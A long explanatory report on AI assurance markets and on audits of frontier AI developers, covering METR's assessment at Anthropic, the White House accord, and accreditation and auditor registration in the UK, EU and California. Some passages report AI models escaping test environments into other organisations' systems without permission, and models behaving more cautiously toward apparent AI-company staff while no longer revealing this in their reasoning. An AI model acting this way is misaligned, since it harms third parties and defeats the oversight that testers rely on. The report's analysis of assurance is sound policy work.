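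*Assuring growth* (2024), a Social Market Foundation think-tank paper that urges Britain to get a head start in AI assurance, projects a global market of $276 billion by 2030. This figure covers technology for AI security, authentication and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as well as auditing. It is 50% more than the $184 billion at which some studies cited by DSIT valued the entire AI industry in 2024. DSIT itself writes of a future "multi-billion-dollar industry", but that phrase links to an outside market report. None of these is a measurement, and they are a poor basis for planning by a company deciding whether to enter the market.

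### Who supplies assurance

Specialist AI assurance firms are mostly small, and their main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Research by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, found that larger suppliers tend to audit a system over its whole life cycle and give tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tend to offer more hands-off governance audits. A small firm's report may therefore cover less than its title suggests.

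Large accounting firms have well-known brands and existing clients. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* advertises services ranging from "readiness" to formal independent assurance. A buyer might ask whether the people who prepare a client also assess it. But accounting firms may have been a minor part of the British market when Frontier studied it. Specialists and developers employed 96% of the workforce, leaving about 500 people across the other 215 firms, an average of two or three each.

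Certification bodies such as BSI sell audits against published standards, and test laboratories measure performance. British police hired the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to independently test the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, along with the defence company QinetiQ, which runs tests at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. Non-profits and universities also do some of this work, but DSIT leaves them out of its figures because they don't sell commercial services.

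### Who pays, and why

Reputation is the best-evidenced motive for buying AI assurance. Frontier's analysis for DSIT suggests that most buyers want to protect their reputation and may not appreciate assurance's other benefits. This motive affects what they buy, since a company worried about headlines may be satisfied with a certificate for its website, while one that wants to find faults will pay for an assessor to spend a morning in the recruiting office.

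Some organisations buy AI assurance because they can't do the work themselves. In 15 interviews with people in British defence, security and policing, Karner and colleagues found that organisations turn to outside firms because they are short of skills, money and time, and because they distrust suppliers, whom some interviewees accused of assessing their own products. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible. An intelligence organisation with plenty of technical staff does nearly all its assurance in-house and buys outside tools only for specialised tests, partly because it adopted AI before there was much of a market.

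Regulation creates demand even across borders. The DRCF found British buyers looking to the EU AI Act and New York City's bias audit law. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, predicts in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* that compulsory EU conformity assessments for high-risk systems will create "hard demand". But the Act lets the developers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, do these assessments themselves. Audit duties for frontier developers apply to only a handful of companies.

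Customers can also require assurance in their contracts, as the warehouse company did. techUK wrote in June 2026 that procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation, but it gave no figures and its members include assurance firms. Governments could have a larger effect because they buy so much. In 2024 DSIT planned to include a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials in public procurement, but suppliers could complete it without hiring an assurance firm.

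Insurance could in theory create a lot of demand for AI assurance. Suppose a safe hiring tool has a 1% chance of causing a £1 million claim in a year, and a risky one has a 5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart, and covers equal numbers of each, must charge about £30,000 per tool to cover its claims. If an £8,000 test could identify the safe tools, the insurer could charge their owners £10,000, and each owner would save £12,000 after paying for the test.

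However, the insurer has to know that tools which pass the test cause fewer claims, and it takes years of claims to find out. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, therefore warns in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (March 2026) that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for assurance. It expects the two to grow together and insurance to deal mainly with legal liability. A rejected applicant who never sues would therefore not affect the premium.

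Insurers and brokers are more enthusiastic, but they have something to sell:

- The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that insurers can't meaningfully price a model that nobody can evaluate independently, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.
- In a survey by the insurers Munich Re and ERGO, which the same article cites, 63% of executives wanted cover for AI risks. Wanting cover is not the same as buying it.
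- Armilla's *Covering AI* describes large customers that now require AI cover from their suppliers. This may be true of Armilla's own clients, but it isn't evidence about suppliers in general.

The evidence on investors is the most limited. techUK writes that investors require assurance evidence before they put money in, but again gives no data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says more cautiously that assurance can signal to investors that a company has reduced the risk of an expensive failure, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*.

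### What holds demand down

Despite these motives, the market is still modest. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, also from March 2026, calls demand for independent assurance "currently low" and finds that customers request monitoring after launch least. Such monitoring is also one of the steps banks most often skip.

The warehouse company has no legal duty to hire an outside auditor, so it weighs an audit against its other spending. A single test may cost £5,000 to £10,000. Certification can take much longer than a test. In cyber security, approval under the international Common Criteria scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms in a 2021 survey said the cost had put them off. Some people also consider assurance a distraction. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees said colleagues in defence see it as "standing still and thinking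 about the problem" while others run towards delivery.

Many potential buyers don't know what is on offer. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments, but 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red-teaming. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing British rules. Many of the rest ought to be natural customers for assurance, but they won't buy services they don't know about.

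A buyer also gets only part of the benefit. When the audit in Leeds led the developer to fix how the tool reads columns, every other employer using the tool, and their applicants, benefited for free. Each employer therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists call this benefit to others a *positive externality*, and Frontier lists it among four barriers to the market. The others are uncertainty about AI, failure to coordinate, and information asymmetry, where one side of a sale knows more than the other.

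### When buyers can't tell good work from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the trade in second-hand cars to show how information asymmetry can ruin a market. The same reasoning applies to audits. Suppose a buyer can't tell the report of a careful audit from that of a quick one. The careful audit costs the audit firm £9,000 to carry out and is worth £15,000 to the buyer. The quick one costs £2,000 and is worth £3,000.

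If four in ten firms are careful, an audit is worth £7,800 on average (0.4 × £15,000 + 0.6 × £3,000), and a sensible buyer won't pay more. Careful firms can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave or start doing quick audits. Once buyers realise that only quick audits remain, they pay at most £3,000. With these numbers, careful firms survive only while they make up at least half of the market. Their exit is a loss because a careful audit creates £6,000 of value after costs, while a quick one creates only £1,000.

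A bad audit can be harder to detect than a bad car, because the buyer may never learn that the audit missed a fault. A careless audit of a fair tool also reaches the same conclusion as a careful one. Some buyers don't mind carelessness, because they only want a clean report to show customers. If the developer is one of them, a quick audit suits it better, and the report misleads the warehouse company and its applicants.

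Some evidence suggests that buyers have this problem. The government's roadmap describes the quality of British assurance services as "currently unclear". Karner and colleagues found that public bodies struggle to judge which firms are good, and often adapt their own processes instead of buying. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used problematic measures. This evidence is only indirect, because a careful firm can use a poor tool sensibly.

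Nobody has shown that good firms are leaving the market. DSIT counted 84 specialist assurance firms, up from 17 in an earlier government study, and 80% of the 84 showed signs of growth. But the two counts may be based on different search methods, and the quality of assurance can still fall in a growing market if most of the new firms do quick assessments.

Buyers who cannot judge the quality of an assurance firm's work can rely on its reputation, which a well-known accounting firm has reason to protect. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups did rely on familiar brands and quality marks, but this favours large firms over careful small ones. An assurance firm could also offer to pay part of the loss if a system it passed goes wrong, which would be expensive for a firm that does quick audits. The British government is working on a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance practitioners.

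A buyer can also test the bidders itself. The warehouse company's analyst could take 500 old CVs and their scores, remove the names, and lower the scores of everyone who came through temping agencies. The company would then give the CVs and scores to each bidder, ask it to look for unfair patterns, and explain afterwards what the analyst had done. A firm that finds this pattern might still miss others, but a firm that doesn't find it is probably not worth hiring.

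## How do outsiders assess the developers of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. A handful of companies build them, and many others rent them to make products. If the developer of the CV tool in Leeds rents one, the warehouse company can test the tool on its own applicants but can't examine the model underneath, and the tool's developer can see little more of it. Both depend on what outsiders find out about the company that built the model.

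### Why this differs from auditing a product

The assurance firm in Leeds tested the tool by counting failures. That doesn't work for the harms people fear most from frontier models, which are very severe but far too rare to turn up in a sample of conversations. Assessors can instead ask whether a model could give a determined user real help with a biological weapon, for example, and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent that. Their answers are hard to compare, partly because people don't agree on the key risks or how they might arise, as the Center for Democracy and Technology observes.

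Tests of frontier models can also do damage themselves, a risk that does not arise when testing a CV tool. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

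A developer's staff may be working with a model that the public has never heard of and that the developer may never release. An outsider who tests only the products on sale will miss this model.

Few people could audit frontier AI developers, even with full access. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. He also thinks a million documents are as useless to auditors as none, so they need access to people more than to data.

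In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. This would give evaluators access to staff, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who regularly socialise with the staff may find it harder to criticise them.

The last difference, which has no parallel in ordinary auditing, is that a model may behave differently depending on who appears to be using it. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models responded more cautiously and reasoned at greater length with users who appeared to be employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they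 recognised the person. Newer ones don't, so a tester can no longer detect this by reading their reasoning. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour in situations it doesn't identify as tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of past behaviour don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, and an assessor would want to sample behaviour and also try to anticipate new problems.

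### What developers have to do

The clearest legal duty is in Illinois, where the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Act also sets requirements for accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, update it annually, and issue a report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. The coalition campaigns for such laws and commented on the wording of this one, so it is not a neutral judge of how well the Act will work.

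Each developer writes its own framework. An auditor who mainly checks whether the company keeps to it could therefore give a clean report to a company with a weak plan. A year is also a long time between audits when models change every few months, although the reports before each deployment fill part of the gap. (California and Virginia have started on a separate problem, which is who may work as an AI auditor at all.)

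In the EU, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning the most capable ones, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception is sensible while assessors are scarce, but a search can also fail because the developer offers poor terms.

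The newest commitment is American and has no legal force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI. As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control:

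1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether they work
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

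In the third layer, the auditor assesses the company's controls but not whether the company has chosen the right ones. The findings go to the board, whereas Illinois has rules on publication.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a schedule the companies had agreed to. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

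Under the ISO/IEC definition, an auditor must have the requirements before starting, but auditors hired in December may have no standards to audit against until the end of January. The schedule also sets no date by which they must finish. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The embarrassment of missing one may be enough to get a contract signed, but probably not to get a difficult audit done.

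### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carried out one of the deepest outside assessments of a frontier developer to date. It wanted to know how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, AI abilities could grow faster than anyone can check them.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

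Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. This took roughly 1,100 hours, compared with 50 to 100 for many of the tests in Singapore's pilot. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR is funded by donations and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

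Anthropic gave METR access to a lot of internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in different kinds of training, and forecasts for a future model, though it could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. That was probably reasonable for this question, since a week of experimenting with a model reveals little about how fast the company is improving it. But it meant METR relied on Anthropic's records being accurate.

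Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate was for *well-specified tasks*, meaning tasks that someone can state clearly and grade. The team was very uncertain, and a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's version of it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because the earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

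Access to unreleased models mattered here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to sustain. He also writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so their finding doesn't appear to reflect their expectations.

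In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff gave a much higher number, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it measures the speed of people's own work rather than the company's overall progress. If a researcher needs two days to program an experiment and then waits five days for the training run, making the programming 12 times faster cuts the total from seven days to a little over five, so the researcher completes only about 35% more experiments. The two figures may even be consistent, since Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers would need to work about ten times faster for AI to double the company's overall progress.

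AI's share of the acceleration is the least certain part. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, along with the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors go faster.

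METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Even so, it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason is plausible and partly about safety, because a rival that learns how to go faster will probably do so. But the same reason would apply to almost any good evidence on this subject, because a chart that proves a method works tends to reveal the method. Edwards predicts that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo goes too far in thinking that a company which reserves the right to redact has already failed on safety. Amodei had promised that Anthropic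 would not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and METR did publish conclusions that were awkward for the company. But the redactions left the public without the means to check those conclusions. A second assessor with the same access could do some of that checking, as could a government office that reads the full version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full version.

### METR on the company's own report

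The awkward conclusions concerned a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research at the company significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where the central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

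The public sentence was true, but a reader would probably not have guessed the figure of 1.97 from it. Only an outsider with access to both versions could have spotted this.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous report, from February, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. That report had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Cotra interpreted the November findings as showing that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. In a securities filing the week METR published, the company said only that it "may imminently meet"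 this threshold.

METR had also reviewed another section of the August report, on models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under quite different terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| | Misalignment review, October | Research acceleration, November |
|---|---|---|
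| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data, the private report and about fifteen interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact anything | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The redacted review deserves more trust than the October one, which needed no redactions largely because METR had seen so little secret information.

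### Levels of assurance

Grading every assessment would make these differences easier to see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving readers more confidence in the findings. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The levels range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

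METR's assessment probably belongs in the lower half of such a scale, despite its unusual access. It lasted eleven weeks, Anthropic chose which requests to grant, and the team would have struggled to detect false records, though nothing suggests there were any. Audits meant to support an agreement between rival companies or countries would need to be reliable even if one party tried to cheat, and nobody can yet sell that level of assurance.

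METR calls its work an assessment, and it has been careful about the word "audit" before. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. The caution makes sense because the main question at Anthropic was how fast progress is going, and the answer to that isn't a pass or a fail.

### Should audits wait for standards?

Desai objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise and appear to customers to have external auditors, even if one received a thorough review and the other received a favourable report on a narrow scope from the firm that helped to design its controls.

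She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of the assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and already has to meet similar requirements, so these rules would favour it over newer competitors, but her description of the gap is accurate. She also concedes that experience in auditing controls doesn't qualify anyone to judge a model's behaviour, which limits firms like hers.

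The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body to write the standards. The companies facing audit would then have a large say in what counts as an independent auditor. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a possible starting point, AEF-1, which is a standard for third-party evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency.

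One reason to start now is the speed of progress. If METR is right, Anthropic has made about as much progress in the past twelve months as would have taken two years at the old pace. If a committee took a year to agree on qualifications, the models it wrote them for would no longer matter much.

Early assessments also show what the standards should contain. Even without a definition of independence, a veto over publication was clearly a bad term, and the November assessment had no such veto. METR showed, without an official standard to follow, that a company's public statement about risk was less informative than its private one. An accord that had waited for perfect rules would have had no auditors in December.

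METR is a weak precedent for the accord in one respect. It depends on donors and on its reputation among researchers, and it insisted on the right to say what it had left out. A firm that wants next year's contract might not insist on that right. The companies could reduce this risk without waiting for a standard by having each auditor publish a one-page statement of what it examined, what the developer refused to show, who could change its report and who paid.

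### What a deployer can infer

If the company that built the model under the CV tool publishes a favourable audit next spring, the warehouse company could reasonably conclude that an outsider has checked the developer's controls against severe misuse, and that the controls were working at the time. This matters more if the tool is an agent, because a model that has broken out of a test environment might also access personnel records it shouldn't. Findings about the controls that prevent this are therefore worth reading closely.

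The audit wouldn't show whether the tool ranks supervisors well or treats people from temping agencies fairly. METR's 1,100 hours at Anthropic covered neither question. The audit may also concern a newer model than the one in the tool, or one the developer never released. A model from a smaller developer without such an audit isn't necessarily less safe. The accord covers only six companies and, as Desai notes, small firms may not be able to afford the process.

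If frontier models are improving twice as fast, the tool's developer will probably want to switch models more often, and each switch can change every applicant's score. That makes the clause requiring 30 days' notice of updates more valuable, and the AI lead should plan for more frequent retests. If, as the Transluce result suggests, models are more careful with people who seem to work for an AI company, tests by the developer's own staff may look slightly better than the results in Leeds, so the analyst should run her tests from an ordinary recruiter's account.

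## Who checks the assurance firms?

Suppose the developer of the CV tool sends the warehouse company a copy of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The AI lead in Leeds has never heard of the firm that issued it and can't repeat the audit. But she can find out who has checked the firm, because management system certificates come with a chain of checks that other industries have used for decades. Most AI assurance, including the bias audit in Leeds, has no such chain, though Britain and California have started to build something like one.

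### The chain behind a certificate

A certifier audits companies against a standard. An accreditation body checks the certifier, and accreditation bodies from other countries check the accreditation body. For the developer's certificate, the chain looks like this:

| Who gets checked | Who checks | Standard | What the checkers look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | A certifier, such as BSI | ISO/IEC 42001 | How the developer manages AI |
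| The certifier | An accreditation body (in Britain, UKAS) | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Procedures, staff, files and some audits in progress |
| The accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 | How it assesses certifiers |

Members of Global ACI, an international association of accreditation bodies, evaluate each other and agree to recognise each other's work. A certificate with Dutch accreditation should therefore be as acceptable in the UK as one with British accreditation. A weakness of peer review is that members may be lenient because they could be the ones under review next year. However, they also have a reason to be strict, since all of them lose if one member damages trust in accreditation.

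Each layer of checking is further removed from the CV tool than the one before. UKAS may watch the certifier's auditors at work but doesn't audit the developer again, and a visiting team from abroad mainly examines how UKAS works.

### What a certifier of AI management must do

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for those that certify AI management systems. India's accreditation body, NABCB, sets out the two standards side by side in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

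Certifiers are not allowed to give the companies they certify advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also can't carry out those companies' internal audits, even under another name. If an auditor finds that a developer has no rule for approving changes to its scoring model, the auditor can report the gap but can't draft the rule.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask what the client wants to keep confidential, such as source code or raw data, and decide whether it can do a proper audit without it. If it can't, the audit doesn't go ahead until the client grants access. This is stricter than what happened in Leeds, where the firm finished its tests and reported that the developer had withheld its training data.

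The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products. A brochure for an "ISO-certified CV tool" would break this rule, and the certifier would have to act on it. The certificate must also identify the version of the *statement of applicability*, which defines the scope and shows which controls the company applies. The AI lead should ask for this document too, because the developer may have left the CV tool out of it.

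The certifier must also keep checking its auditors by watching them on site, reading their reports and collecting feedback from clients or the market. Client feedback is useful but biased, because clients are more likely to complain about an auditor who finds too many problems than about one who finds too few.

### Where British accreditation stands

UKAS ran a pilot before it accredited any certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2025 seven were close to finishing and twelve more had applications under way. UKAS staff were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI was the first to qualify and announced its accreditation on 17 November (BSI, 2025). ISOQAR had followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also qualified. The pilot is now over, and UKAS's ordinary operations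 team handles new applications, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

For almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published in 2023, no certificate against it could carry UKAS accreditation. Some certificates carried foreign accreditation instead. BSI, for example, is also accredited in the Netherlands and, since March 2026, by an American body. A certifier with no accreditation can still sell certificates and may do careful work, but no independent body has checked that it does.

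The AI lead can look up the certifier in UKAS's public list. She might also ask whether the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42006, because when UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, it mentioned only the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. UKAS's current page lists both standards.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the leader of an audit team needs experience of at least three AI management audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can count instead. A certificate from 2026 may therefore come from a team whose leader has experience of information security audits but not of AI management audits.

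### Notified bodies in the EU

Accreditation is voluntary for most of this work, but EU law requires an outside check of some products before they can be sold. The firms that do these checks are called *notified bodies* because a national government designates them and notifies the European Commission.

A notified body examines the AI system as well as the developer's quality management. Annex VII of the EU AI Act gives it full access to the training and testing data. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model. The CV tool's developer would have had to give a notified body its training data to get a certificate.

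But hiring tools don't need one. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sorts high-risk systems as follows:

- **Biometric systems**, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition. The developer can assess its own system if it has fully applied the official European standards. If it hasn't, or if those standards don't exist yet, it needs a notified body.
- **Other sensitive uses**, including hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. The developer assesses its own system.
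- **AI in products that already have safety laws**, such as medical devices and machinery. The developer follows the existing procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body.

The retina-screening algorithm that struggled in Indian clinics would probably need assessment by a notified body in Europe because it is a medical device, while Amsterdam's welfare model probably would not. Both can do serious harm, so risk alone doesn't easily justify the difference. The Act's preamble gives a practical reason. Professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, so the preamble limits outside assessment of other systems "at least in an initial phase". The EU therefore let developers assess their own hiring tools partly because it doubted that enough people knew how to check them.

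### Britain starts with people

The UK government faced the same shortage in its 2025 roadmap, and compared three ways of raising the quality of assurance firms.

| Route | What somebody checks | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional credentials | A person's skills and conduct | Demand is growing, and auditing is mature enough to start with | Needs training courses that are still scarce |
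| Certified processes | A method, such as a bias audit | Buyers know what they will get | Slow, expensive for small firms, and methods are still changing |
| Accredited firms | A firm's competence and impartiality | A mark that other countries recognise | Services vary too much for one set of requirements, and there are few standards |

The UK government chose to begin with credentials. It thought certifying methods now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and that a certified method is hard to update when better ones appear. Both points are reasonable. If Britain had certified a method for testing chatbots in 2023, firms might still be using it to test agents.

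Credentials also have drawbacks. A credential belongs to a person, who may leave the firm or whose manager may edit the report. Credentials take time to create, and the government considered it too early for a regulated profession. Its model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets out what a good professional in each specialism should be able to do. Accreditation has moved faster in the one area with a complete set of standards. BSI announced its accreditation less than eleven weeks after the roadmap appeared.

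To build the profession, the government planned a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that work on standards. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported its launch on 9 June 2026, in partnership with BCS, the chartered institute for IT. The roadmap gives it three jobs for its first year:

1. Write a voluntary code of ethics.
2. Help develop a framework of the skills that assurance work requires.
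3. Map what information each type of assurance service needs from its clients.

A certification or registration scheme for individuals would come later, probably for auditors first. The launch came nine months after the roadmap. If the first year counts from the launch, the code and the framework are due around June 2027. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and a later government could change the plan.

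In 2025, no certificate for AI assurance skills came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. PECB, a company that certifies individuals, now has UKAS accreditation for its ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor scheme. This helps buyers who want a management system audit, but not those who want to know whether a tester can find bias in CV scores.

### California registers auditors

California is regulating AI auditors by law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One creates an official title for expert auditors, and the other creates a compulsory register.

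The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an *independent verification organisation* (IVO). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. It must also develop a procedure for suspending IVOs that takes account of false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

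IVOs will report every year on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence. They may redact these reports, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. METR had to negotiate for similar openness about the redactions in its report on Anthropic.

The law doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can take an audit into account, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The original bill went much further and would have protected developers from civil claims if a private body had certified their AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If the body had certified a system by mistake, people injured by that system could have lost their claim against the developer. A later version, which the California State Assembly analysed,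 included a state commission to write two levels of safety standards, but legislators removed the commission in August 2026.

The second law, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs for its AI to comply with state law. If a warehouse company in Fresno uses the CV tool, an audit of its safeguards against illegal discrimination would probably be covered. The company may care more about whether the tool picks supervisors who stay for a year, but a study of that probably wouldn't be covered.

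Registered auditors have to follow several rules on independence:

- A firm can't audit a system or control that it designed, built or ran for the client.
- An auditor can't seek or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit.
- A firm can't assign an auditor who held a responsible role in the audited work at the client within the past 12 months.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for the client in the year after the audit. The final law leaves this out, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client the day after finishing the audit.

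The rules on reports are stronger. The auditor must describe what it didn't assess and any serious gaps in its evidence or access, and must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Licensed accountants meet the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

The agency publishes each registered firm's description of itself and its methods, takes reports of misconduct from the public, and can remove firms that break the rules. Firms don't have to take an exam to register. Buyers will be able to see who a firm is and which standards it claims to apply, but not how good its work is.

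### The software industry's objection

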